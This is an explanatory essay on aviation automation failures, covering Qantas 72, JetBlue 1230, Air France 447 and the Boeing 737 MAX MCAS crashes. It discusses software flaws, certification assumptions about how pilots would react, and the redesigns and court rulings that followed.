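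The captain pulled back on the sidestick promptly both times, and the aircraft recovered once the false command had ended. The crew could have prevented the first pitch-down only by switching off the air data part of unit 1 during the preceding two minutes. They had little reason to do so, because the warning screen showed a fault in the inertial part of unit 1, which measures attitude and movement, but none in the air data part. The autopilot had also disconnected, the captain's airspeed and altitude readings were fluctuating, and the aircraft was warning of both a stall and excessive speed. The ATSB concluded that it wasn't reasonable to expect most crews to identify the right action in time.

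Qantas engineers, consulted by satellite phone, noticed that unit 1 was common to the fault messages, but they suggested switching off one of the flight control computers, which made no difference to the warnings. The captain flew by hand using the standby instruments and landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia, 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off both parts of a unit if the inertial fault appeared. On 27 December 2008 the same failure occurred on another Qantas A330, and the crew switched off the air data part after 28 seconds. In 2006, before anyone understood the failure, a crew had taken 30 minutes. The comparison shows how much faster a crew can act when someone else has already diagnosed the failure, but it doesn't prove that the new procedure prevented an accident, because neither of those flights pitched down.

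### Why nobody found the flaw

Airbus introduced the flaw while fixing another problem. It had started with the A320's angle-of-attack software, which didn't hold old values. In December 1991, during a test flight of the closely related A340, both sensors on the right were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected the correct one on the left. Airbus redesigned the software and added the 1.2-second hold. Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could rely on an old angle while manoeuvring, so the software had to accept a fresh angle before it could hold another.

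The safety assessment for the flight controls ran to more than 2,000 pages and included the right hazard, a pitch-down "that cannot be counteracted by the crew". But the only cause it identified was two units giving wrong angles at the same time, which Airbus calculated would happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

Engineers can look for such causes by working forwards from the known failures of each component to their consequences, or backwards from the hazard to anything that could produce it. Working forwards was unlikely to succeed here, because Northrop Grumman, which made the data units, had not listed repeated spikes among their possible failures. Airbus knew that spikes occurred, but had seen very few on any one flight. Almost 20 years later, the ATSB could not establish exactly why working backwards had also failed.

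Testing also concentrated on failures engineers already knew about, because there were far too many possible patterns of input to try them all. Airbus could simulate the whole flight control system before building it, and it tested the redesigned software against the situation that had prompted the change. But nobody was likely to try two spikes 1.2 seconds apart without already suspecting the flaw. EASA told the ATSB that a regulator wouldn't generally look closely at a design change of this kind.

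The ATSB doubted that it was useful to call this a missing requirement, for much the same reason that Prokop gave about the date line. A requirement to withstand any failure of a single unit might not have prompted more tests, since Airbus already assumed that the software could do so. A requirement to withstand repeated spikes would probably have worked, but someone would have had to think of the problem first.

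The ATSB's more practical suggestion was to check every type of input in each mode of the software, especially at the transitions between modes. Engineers couldn't do this for an entire flight control system, but they could for a small change to a critical function. The suggestion seems right, because the flaw was in a single transition, from holding an old angle to accepting new ones.

### Inside the certification limit

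Airbus had rated this kind of pitch-down as hazardous, one step below catastrophic, so the rules allowed it at most once in 10 million flight hours. By the end of 2009, A330s and A340s had flown over 28 million hours with one such event:

1 ÷ 28,000,000 ≈ 3.6 in 100 million per flight hour

This is about a third of the limit, so the ATSB found the aircraft's record consistent with the certification requirements. It also agreed with the hazard category, because a much worse outcome was very unlikely. The elevators had moved almost as far as the faulty command could push them, and the protections that caused the pitch-down were weaker or inactive near the ground. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even when the pilots did nothing.

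However, a single event is weak evidence of a rate. One event in 28 million hours is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in a billion to 2 in 10 million per hour, and the upper end of that range exceeds the limit. The record is stronger evidence that Airbus missed its own target for this failure, which was less than one in a billion per hour. At exactly one in a billion, there would have been only about a 3% chance of even one event in 28 million hours.

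Luck also contributed a lot to the low rate. The rate depended on data units rarely producing repeated spikes, which ATSB knew of on only three flights in 128 million hours of unit operation. When regulators approved the aircraft, nobody had estimated how often this would happen. If the data units had failed in this way ten times as often, the same software would probably have exceeded the limit.

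Compliance here means that the harm was no more frequent than regulators had agreed to tolerate, not that the software worked as its designers intended. The limit would have allowed nearly three such accidents in 28 million hours. Airbus treated the software's behavior as a defect and removed the 1.2-second hold. The new software also rejects a unit whose angle-of-attack readings keep jumping.

### JetBlue 1230 and the recall

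On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. The independent site NTSB Reports (2025) reproduces the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa, where 15 people went to hospital, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025).

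This time the autopilot stayed engaged and corrected the pitch-down by itself. The French investigation agency's notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, reports that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds. Pilots surprised by a stall in the simulator experiment took about four seconds to begin responding, so a human would probably not have corrected it sooner. On both flights, people were hurt before any pilot could have corrected the pitch-down.

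The suspected component was the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), part of the A320's primary flight control system. A recent version of its software, L104, appeared vulnerable to corrupted data. On 28 November Airbus told airlines to go back to the previous version, L103+, and EASA and the FAA made this compulsory the same day.

The order affected about 6,000 aircraft, and airlines had until 30 November to comply, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*. Newer aircraft needed only the old software, which took a few hours at most to install, while older ones needed different hardware. *Airbus Warns A320 Fleet Needs Software Fix After Incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) put the older group at about 1,000. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported that, within days, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed modification.

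The response was broad for a 100-foot loss of altitude because regulators were considering what else the fault could do. EASA (2026) warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move in a way that overstressed the aircraft's structure. Airlines could act quickly after JetBlue 1230 because they could go back to an earlier version of the software. After Qantas 72 there was no safe earlier version, so crews relied on the new procedure while Airbus rewrote the software. Regulators did not certify the rewritten software for most A330 and A340 models until 2011.

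### What caused the JetBlue pitch-down

Airbus (2025) said in its statement on the recall that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". The suspected mechanism is a single event upset, in which one high-energy particle changes a 0 to a 1, or the reverse, in a computer's memory or processor. This does no lasting damage to the chip, and restarting the computer clears the error.

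Airbus seems to have reached this explanation by elimination. *Single Event Upset*, an article from SIDC, Belgium's solar research centre, reports that engineers tested possible causes in a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything except an upset. This is reasonable evidence, but weaker than finding the corrupted data. Elimination can identify the true cause only if it is among the candidates, and in the Qantas 72 investigation it was not.

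The NTSB has been more cautious. Its preliminary report, dated 29 January 2026 according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, says that Airbus identified the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor. The report doesn't mention radiation. The investigation was still open in August 2026, and the NTSB seems to have published no later report.

Space-weather scientists particularly doubt that the radiation was solar. SIDC points out that no burst of solar protons was in progress on 30 October, so a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is more likely. Cosmic rays arrive all the time, so if one was responsible, keeping aircraft away from solar storms would not have prevented the incident.

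A powerful solar storm on 11 November, when airlines were still using L104, raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its normal level. EASA's later directive mentions only the one pitch-down. This is weak evidence against a simple link with solar radiation, because a rare fault could easily fail to recur during one storm.

It's also unclear why new software would make the computer more vulnerable to particles. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels didn't cross-check, and that its programmers didn't protect the new data with enough safeguards, such as keeping three copies. He calls this a guess, and other changes, such as the accidental removal of an existing check, would also explain why the older version is safe.

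According to BEA's notice, the pitch-down probably happened while control was switching from one ELAC to another. If so, the system may have detected a fault and then mishandled the switch. The flaw on Qantas 72 was also in a transition, but nothing published so far shows that the two incidents had similar causes.

### Protecting software from flipped bits

SIDC cites an estimate that upsets during the November storm could have reached about 60 per hour in each gigabyte of aircraft memory. At that rate, a particle would corrupt a particular four-byte number about once in 4 million hours. If the normal rate is a tenth of that, it would happen about once in 40 million hours. These figures are rough, because chips differ and many flipped bits do no harm. But both are far more frequent than once in a billion hours, so any number whose corruption alone could cause a catastrophe needs protection.

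Airliners typically have memory that corrects its own errors. Parity, the simplest form of error checking, adds a bit to each group of bits so that the number of 1s is always even. If one bit flips, the number becomes odd and the computer detects the error. A Hamming code uses several overlapping parity bits, which together identify the flipped bit so that the computer can flip it back. These methods don't protect data while the processor is working on it. Radiation-resistant chips would help, but they are bigger, heavier and slower.

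Software can provide some of the missing protection. Daniels lists measures from the guidance that accompanies DO-178C, such as repeating a calculation, storing constants in memory that can't change, and regularly rewriting the settings of other devices in case they have been corrupted. On the A380's landing gear, his team stored three copies of each critical value, one of them with every 0 and 1 swapped. If a fault overwrote all three with the same number, the swapped copy would no longer be the opposite of the other two.

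These checks take processing time that flight computers may not have. After Qantas 72, Northrop Grumman tried making its data units compare the values and labels they sent with the ones they should have sent. That might have caught the false spikes, but it interfered with the units' fastest tasks. So the company made an existing check more sensitive, so that a unit would stop transmitting after two consecutive failures instead of three.

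## Air France 447 and the sudden handover to the crew

On Qantas 72, the flight control computers acted on false data. Eight months later, on the night of 1 June 2009, the computers of another Airbus A330 detected that their data were unreliable and left the flying to the pilots. The aircraft, Air France flight 447, was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. It stalled and hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

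The engines and flight controls were working normally. For BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), investigators simulated about the first 50 seconds and found that if the pilot had not touched the sidestick, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left, but its pitch and altitude would barely have changed. So the crew's task as the human fallback was fairly easy in principle. They had to keep the wings level until the ice melted.

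### Why the autopilot disconnected

An aircraft works out its airspeed from two pressures. A Pitot probe, a small tube that faces forwards, measures the total pressure of the oncoming air. Other sensors measure the static pressure, which is the pressure of the surrounding air without the effect of the aircraft's motion. At low speeds, the relationship is:

airspeed = √(2 × (total pressure − static pressure) ÷ air density)

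An airliner's computers also correct for the compression of air at high speed. If something blocks the pitot tube, the measured total pressure falls towards the static pressure, so the calculated speed falls too.

Ice crystals can block a probe at high altitude. They bounce off the outside without leaving visible ice, but they can collect inside the tube faster than its heater melts them. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two. BEA gives the example of an A330 at 35,000 feet whose airspeed display should read 272 knots. Enough ice in the probe could reduce the displayed speed to 97 knots and make the altimeter read about 300 feet too low.

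The A330 has three airspeed probes, each with its own computer, so the system can reject one reading that disagrees with the other two. On Air France 447, all three readings fell within about four seconds. This was a common-cause failure, because all three probes were flying through the same ice crystals. The autopilot needs at least two sources of air data that agree, so it disconnected. The automatic thrust control disconnected a few seconds later.

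Airbus designed the autopilot to hand control to the crew when its speed readings became unreliable. There is a good case for this design, because an autopilot using a false speed could make violent corrections to an aircraft that was flying normally. In two earlier incidents, crews switched an autopilot back on when two of the speed readings agreed but were both wrong.

The flight control computers also switched from "normal law" to a simpler mode, "alternate law". In normal law, the computers keep the angle of attack below the stalling angle even if a pilot pulls the sidestick all the way back. In alternate law, the pilots have only a stall warning. It makes sense to switch off this protection when the data are doubtful, because a similar one on Qantas 72 had pitched the aircraft down in response to false data. But the pilots of Air France 447 lost it at the same moment as the autopilot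 and their airspeed readings.

Alternate law also changed how the aircraft handled. The sidestick now moved the ailerons directly, which made it easier to overcorrect a roll. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot has to pull back further and further to hold altitude as the speed drops, which is a clue that a stall is coming. The pilot of an A330 in alternate law doesn't get this clue, and with too little thrust the aircraft can stall while nobody is touching the sidestick.

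### From the handover to the sea

The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier. The copilot in the right seat, who was flying, was 32 and had 2,936 hours of experience. The copilot in the left seat, who was monitoring, was 37 and had 6,547 hours. The table gives times in minutes and seconds from the disconnection.

| Time | Flight | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | At 35,000 feet, the aircraft rolls right. The flying pilot corrects the roll and pulls the nose up. | Sounds twice, for a second or less each time |
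| 0:11 | The monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds". | Silent |
| 0:31 | The left airspeed display is correct again. The aircraft is near 37,000 feet and about 50 knots slower. | Silent |
| 0:46 | At 37,500 feet, the flying pilot selects full thrust and keeps pulling up. | Starts to sound continuously |
| About 1:00 | The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet and begins to fall. | Sounding |
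| 1:37 | The captain returns. The aircraft is at about 35,000 feet, falling at 10,000 feet per minute. | Stops a few seconds later, after 54 seconds |
| 1:40 to 4:23 | The aircraft falls to the sea, still stalled. | Restarts ten times |

At one point the aircraft was climbing at 7,000 feet per minute. No airliner has enough thrust to climb that fast at that altitude, so the aircraft was losing speed as it gained height. As it slowed, the wings needed a larger angle of attack to support the same weight. In cruise, the normal angle is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers the stall warning, and each degree corresponds to about 25 knots. A loss of 50 knots therefore uses up most or all of the margin.

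Once the aircraft had stalled, pulling the nose up kept it stalled. Just before impact it was descending at 10,912 feet per minute (about 108 knots) with a ground speed of 107 knots, so it was falling at an angle of about 45 degrees even though its nose was pointing 16 degrees above the horizon. The pilots had no direct display of the angle of attack.

By this stage the stall warning was misleading. It relies on small vanes that measure the angle of attack, which need enough airflow to work. To avoid false alarms, the designers had made the computers ignore the vanes when all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots. In the stall, the measured speeds fell below that limit and the warning stopped. When the flying pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the speeds became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by wrongly pulling up, and the warning stopped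 again.

This flaw probably took effect too late to decide the outcome. The warning had already sounded correctly and continuously for 54 seconds. By the time it stopped, the angle of attack was over 40 degrees, and BEA thought that only a very determined crew who understood the situation could perhaps have recovered.

### Why nobody recognised the stall

None of the three pilots mentioned a stall. Investigators could only infer what the pilots were thinking from the voice recording and control inputs, but several explanations are plausible.

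The flying pilot may have thought the aircraft was going too fast. He said "I have the impression we have speed", cut the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. The noise and vibration of a stall can resemble those of excessive speed. For a while, an arrow on his display also showed the aircraft accelerating, because the airspeed reading had just jumped back from a false low value. The warning screen displayed a maximum speed but no minimum.

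The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show a pilot where to point the nose, may also have misled him. The bars vanished when the speeds disagreed, and their return each time two speeds matched made them look trustworthy. When they came back just before the continuous stall warning, they were guiding him toward a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. Following them would have meant a pitch of about 12.5 degrees, which pilots also learn to use for a stall warning just after take-off.

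The cockpit was also noisy. An alert for leaving the assigned altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning. Messages about failed systems came and went on the warning screen. The pilots needed to know that the airspeed readings were unreliable, but none of the messages indicated this, even though the computers had rejected the readings for that reason.

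Neither pilot could easily see what the other was doing with his sidestick. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The flying pilot agreed and lowered the nose a little, but not enough to stop the climb. The monitoring pilot then went back to working out what had failed and calling the captain.

The BEA found the pilot's first sharp pull on the sidestick fairly easy to understand as a startled reaction to the autopilot disconnecting at night and in turbulence. It found it much harder to explain why he kept pulling.

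### What other crews had done

Other crews had faced the same fault and survived. BEA studied 13 cases in which A330s or A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected in every case, and the stall warning sounded in nine. Apart from five deliberate descents, the aircraft stayed within about 1,000 feet of their original altitude, and every crew eventually re-engaged the autopilot.

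The crews hadn't done what the designers expected, although the outcomes look like a good record for the human fallback. Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed was to switch off the automatic systems, then set a known pitch and thrust. There was no sign that any of the 13 crews had applied it, and four had not identified the problem. Most kept the aircraft at roughly its cruising attitude until the ice melted, which was close to what the procedure would have achieved.

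A TAM flight in 2003 came much closer to the Air France accident. After at least two probes iced up, both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the sidestick would go. The nose rose to 13 degrees and the stall warning sounded several times. But this crew pushed the nose down firmly each time, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. Both crews made much the same initial mistake, so the difference between the two flights seems to have been how they responded to the stall warning.

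BEA also compared crew accounts from 17 similar events, two of which were among the 13. Adding the TAM flight and Air France 447 brings the total to 30 events, with one crash, so the human fallback failed about 3% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because other crews had the same problem on flights that left too little data to study. Still, 3% is within HSE's range for control room operators.

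Before the accident, Airbus, Air France and the regulators treated the risk as under control, because a procedure existed and no crew had strayed far from its flight path. They assumed crews would follow the procedure, but crews weren't doing so. The same kind of assumption also mattered in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had described this problem a quarter of a century earlier. It dealt mainly with industrial plants, where designers automated a process because they considered the human operator unreliable, then left the operator to do whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. This tended to be the hardest part of the job.

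Automation also removes the practice that would prepare someone for that part. An operator who rarely controls the process by hand becomes slower and clumsier at it, and has little recent experience to help diagnose a fault. Watching a machine that almost never fails is a poor substitute, because people can't concentrate on it for long. So Bainbridge concluded that a more advanced control system may depend more heavily on its human operator. The most reliable systems may need the most operator training, since operators get the least practice with them.

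Air France 447's autopilot flew the easy part of the cruise and disconnected in a storm. In the 30 days before the accident, the pilot at the controls had logged 61 hours but only two take-offs and one landing. He had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator four months earlier, but at low altitude, knowing what was coming, and without the many messages he later faced. His stall training was also at low altitude, and he expected the warning. Landman and colleagues found that pilots are much less likely to begin with the correct input when a stall surprises them.

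A single accident can't show that automation weakens pilots' skills, but another simulator experiment tested this more directly. Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 hours, flew arrivals and approaches with different amounts of automation. Only two said they ever practised with all of it switched off.

The pilots' basic handling was mostly intact. They went off course on 1 of 48 occasions when flying an arrival entirely by hand. They had more trouble during a missed approach, the busiest phase, when they failed to meet 12 of 32 speed targets without the flight director and 2 of 32 with it.

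The pilots' mental skills had declined more. Without the navigation computer, only one of the 16 pilots completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum permitted height.

The experimenters also gave every pilot a version of the Air France problem by making all the cockpit airspeed displays inaccurate. All 16 noticed something was wrong and 15 eventually diagnosed it, but 15 also followed the false speed until the stall warning went off. Eight of them set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots whose minds had wandered more during the session had more stall warnings, with a correlation of 0.76.

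These results support Bainbridge's argument about diagnosis much better than her argument about manual control. They are not conclusive, because there was no comparison group of pilots who had spent their careers without automation. The correlation between daydreaming and errors doesn't show that daydreaming caused the errors. The test was also harsher than a normal flight in one respect, because the copilot had been told not to help. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instruments did no better than the rest, so more of the same training may not be enough.

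### Is the trade worth it?

One reply to Bainbridge is that flying with automation is extremely safe. By the end of 2009, A330s and A340s had flown over 28 million hours, and Air France 447 was their only fatal crash in airline service. Autopilots fly airliners through the same belt of tropical storms thousands of times a year without incident.

Automation can make pilots worse at handling emergencies and still make flying safer. Suppose that without automation a crew faces a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours and mishandles 1 in 100 of them, which gives one accident in 100,000 hours. If automation makes those situations 100 times rarer but makes pilots ten times as likely to mishandle them, there is one accident in a million hours, a tenth of the original rate. These numbers are invented. The real safety record also reflects better engines, weather forecasts and air traffic control,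 so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from automation.

The record is a strong reason to keep the autopilot, but it doesn't justify the way this one handed control to the crew. The inertial units still measured the aircraft's pitch correctly. Holding a fixed pitch and thrust is simple, and in principle a computer could have done it while alerting the pilots that the airspeed was unreliable. That would have given them a minute or two to understand the problem before they had to fly manually.

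### Probes, training and the courts

In 2009 EASA ordered airlines to remove one model of Pitot probe from A330s and A340s, and to use another manufacturer's probes in at least two of the three positions. The newer probes resist ice better, and mixing two designs makes it less likely that all three will fail together. All three can still fail together, because enough ice crystals can overwhelm any probe's heater.

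Aircraft manufacturers changed the stall procedure in 2010. Pilots had learned to apply full thrust and lose as little height as possible, which works for a slight loss of speed near the ground but not for a stall at 38,000 feet. The new procedure starts with lowering the nose. Since 2019, American airlines have also had to train their pilots in full stalls and in flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings.

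Several of BEA's 41 recommendations were about making simulator training less predictable. A later experiment supports this, as pilots who trained with unpredictable and varied scenarios coped better with an unexpected problem than pilots with the usual training, and did equally well on the familiar tests. BEA also questioned whether the flight director should come back automatically after a fault, and suggested adding a visual stall warning and keeping the stall warning active at all speeds.

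Relatives of the victims waited 17 years for a conviction. A French court first acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter in 2023. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the judges accepted that the companies had made some careless errors but found no indisputable causal link with the crash. That link is hard to prove when the last failure was the pilots' response, because prosecutors must show that better information or training would have changed it.

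On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal overturned the acquittal of Airbus and Air France and held them "solely and entirely responsible". Each received the maximum fine of €225,000 and said it would appeal, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). France 24's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) reports that Airbus planned to take its case to France's highest court.

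## The Boeing 737 MAX and the assumed reaction of pilots

Before Air France 447, Airbus and its regulators relied on a procedure that crews weren't following. Boeing also relied on a pilot procedure when it certified the 737 MAX, and this determined how much protection the design had. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software could push the nose down without instruction from the pilots. In 2018 and 2019, it did so on two flights, each time because of false data from a single sensor, and 346 people died.

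### What MCAS was for

In 2011 Boeing needed to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus A320, and it chose to modify the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits too low for larger engines to fit in the old position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which investigated the crashes, explains in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that the new position changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack. In one certification manoeuvre, a tight turn at high speed, the control column resisted less as the pilot pulled back, but the rules require a smooth force. Boeing first considered small vanes on the wings, but they didn't solve the problem, so it turned to software.

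MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots control pitch from moment to moment with the elevators, which are hinged to the back of the stabiliser. They also trim the aircraft by adjusting the stabiliser with switches on the control wheel, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. If the stabiliser is far enough out of position, it can overpower the elevators.

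The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes MCAS's original logic. If the autopilot was off, the flaps were retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser to lower the nose. It moved the stabiliser back once the angle had fallen. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches, but if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

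If the sensor was stuck at a high reading, every correction by the pilot led to another activation. If MCAS moved the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot reversed only 2, the stabiliser would be 5 degrees out of position after ten cycles, even though the pilot had responded every time.

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them, so it could not check for a false reading by comparing the two. Birds and airport equipment often damage these sensors. The House committee cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 such cases on American aircraft since the early 1990s.

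Boeing had already built a safer MCAS for the KC-46, a military refuelling aircraft. That version took data from at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power. The pilot could override it by pulling back on the column.

### Two crashes and a flight that survived

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The same aircraft had nearly crashed on its previous flight, with a different crew. On both flights, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The high reading set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the captain's airspeed and altitude displays disagree with the copilot's.

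The first crew countered several activations before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself nose down. The captain flipped two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim motor. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he turned it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

The crew of flight 610 countered the first two activations, then extended the flaps, which kept MCAS inactive for almost two minutes. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots responded to every activation but didn't fully reverse the last few.

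Nine days later the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. The agency warned that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim, and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off until landing.

On 10 March 2019, just after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees higher than the right one. The captain partly reversed the first MCAS activation and fully reversed the second, and the crew then seem to have used the cutout switches. But the stabiliser was still out of position, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim worked again for a moment, which suggests that someone had switched it back on. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. All 157 people on board died.

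### How counting on the pilot lowered the rating

During certification, Boeing's engineers had considered what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it shouldn't. For normal flight they put the hazard in the "major" category, two steps below catastrophic. According to the NTSB, the reasoning was:

1. Pilots would readily notice the problem, because the trim wheel beside them would turn, the column would get heavier or the flight path would change.
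2. They could return to level flight using the column alone or the trim switches.
3. If the stabiliser kept moving, they would recognise a "runaway stabiliser" and follow the existing procedure, which includes flipping the cutout switches and trimming by hand.

FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would take "immediate action" to relieve heavy control forces. According to the House committee, it also allowed them to assume that pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser and complete the procedure within four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators that examined the certification, found no studies supporting the guidance on reaction times. In Landman and colleagues' experiment, surprised pilots needed about four seconds just to begin responding.

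The rating then determined how many sensors the design needed. A major failure is allowed to happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and Boeing concluded in its assessment that it could meet this limit without a second sensor. If the engineers had rated the failure as catastrophic, they could not have used a design with one sensor, because the rules do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe.

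If false activations happen once in 100,000 hours and a crash may happen only once in a billion, the earlier formula for a fallback allows pilots to fail at most 1 time in 10,000. With HSE's most generous figure for a human operator, 1 in 100, there would be a crash every 10 million hours, a hundred times too often. The method didn't require this calculation because it assumed that pilots would respond correctly. A joint study by the FAA and industry had warned in 2002 that there were no methods for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

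Three crews faced the fault, and two of them lost the aircraft. Three flights are far too few to establish how often crews would fail, and are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. They aren't compatible with a rate of 1 in 10,000, which would make the probability of two failures in three flights about 3 in 100 million.

### Simulator tests without the alarms

Boeing tested its assumptions on pilots in an engineering simulator. Boeing made the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and watched the nose drop. But it did not simulate the failed sensor that might cause this movement, so the pilots did not face a stick shaker or conflicting airspeed and altitude readings.

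I think of this as the most serious flaw in the assessment, because it measured the wrong probability.

MCAS didn't behave much like a runaway stabiliser either. Boeing's reasoning applied to continuous movement, but MCAS stopped after about ten seconds, or as soon as the pilot touched the trim switches. A pilot could easily conclude that the switches had fixed the problem.

A Boeing simulator test in 2012 had pointed to the danger. Two test pilots faced a runaway during the tight turn that MCAS was meant for. One, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to reach the cutout switch and found the result "catastrophic", because the aircraft had gained too much speed to recover. An engineer asked whether Boeing should raise the rating, since not all pilots would react quickly enough.

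Boeing rated the failure in that manoeuvre as hazardous because it assumed that pilots would be trained and would work as a team. Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA about the result, and the MAX's former chief engineer said he learned of it only while preparing for his interview with the committee.

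The result showed that the outcome depended on a few seconds, and an airline crew with no warning would probably react more slowly than a test pilot in a planned test. The test can't show how often airline crews would be too slow, because it involved only two pilots in an extreme manoeuvre.

### A stronger MCAS that pilots didn't know about

At first MCAS could activate only in fast, hard manoeuvres that are rare on airline flights, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing's pilots reassessed the hazards in a simulator and kept the same ratings.

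Hours after senior managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The hazardous rating therefore relied on trained pilots whose manual no longer mentioned the system. Cost seems to have been one reason for the removal. Minutes of a 2013 meeting record a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and more training.

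Some Boeing engineers asked the right questions about MCAS. In December 2015, one who also checked compliance on the FAA's behalf asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. In June 2016, after MCAS had repeatedly cancelled a test pilot's trim, another engineer asked whether this was a safety problem. A colleague didn't think it was, except that "the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and end up badly out of trim. Another engineer wrongly believed that MCAS would shut down if its data were faulty.

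Participants in a meeting later that month decided against a redesign for this problem, partly because other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react to a failed sensor. They seem to have thought the extra alarms would help the pilots, but on the accident flights the alarms made the problem harder to diagnose.

These emails call for some caution because the committee's Democratic staff selected them from about 600,000 pages of records, and a search that large will often turn up a warning about whatever later went wrong. But the questions about a single sensor and repeated activation were about basic features of the design, and Boeing could have answered them by simulating a failed sensor.

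### Was the existing procedure enough?

Boeing told the committee that its experts had considered a faulty sensor and repeated MCAS activation, and judged that crews could manage with "well-understood piloting techniques and procedures". It also denied hiding MCAS, and said FAA staff had observed the expanded version during flight tests. The flight before Lion Air 610 is the best evidence for Boeing's view of the procedure, because that crew used the cutout switches and landed safely without knowing MCAS existed.

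Maintenance also contributed to the first crash. Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor and that Lion Air's mechanics had no record of testing it properly after fitting it. The previous crew had not logged the stick shaker or their use of the cutout switches, so the next crew didn't know what had worked.

The crew's performance is more contested. When Ethiopia published its final report in 2022, the NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures in place at the time. The pilots had left the engines at high thrust, and the manual trim wheel becomes very hard to turn at high speed.

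This criticism may be correct without justifying the safety assessment. The NTSB argued in 2019 that designers should limit the consequences of human error, since people can be expected to make some errors. None of the three crews, including the one that survived, responded as Boeing had assumed. The crews also had little time to respond. In simulator tests, Indonesian investigators found that after two uncorrected activations, the control column became too heavy to move.

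An FAA draft review after Lion Air 610 found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS, but no breach of the rules. The House committee concluded that two fatal crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the rules were defective. That seems right for the rules on pilot response, because they let Boeing rely on an untested assumption about how pilots would react instead of a second sensor.

### The redesign

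Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020 with a new version of MCAS. The software now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. It also can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter by pulling back on the column alone. Pilots must now train for an MCAS failure in a simulator.

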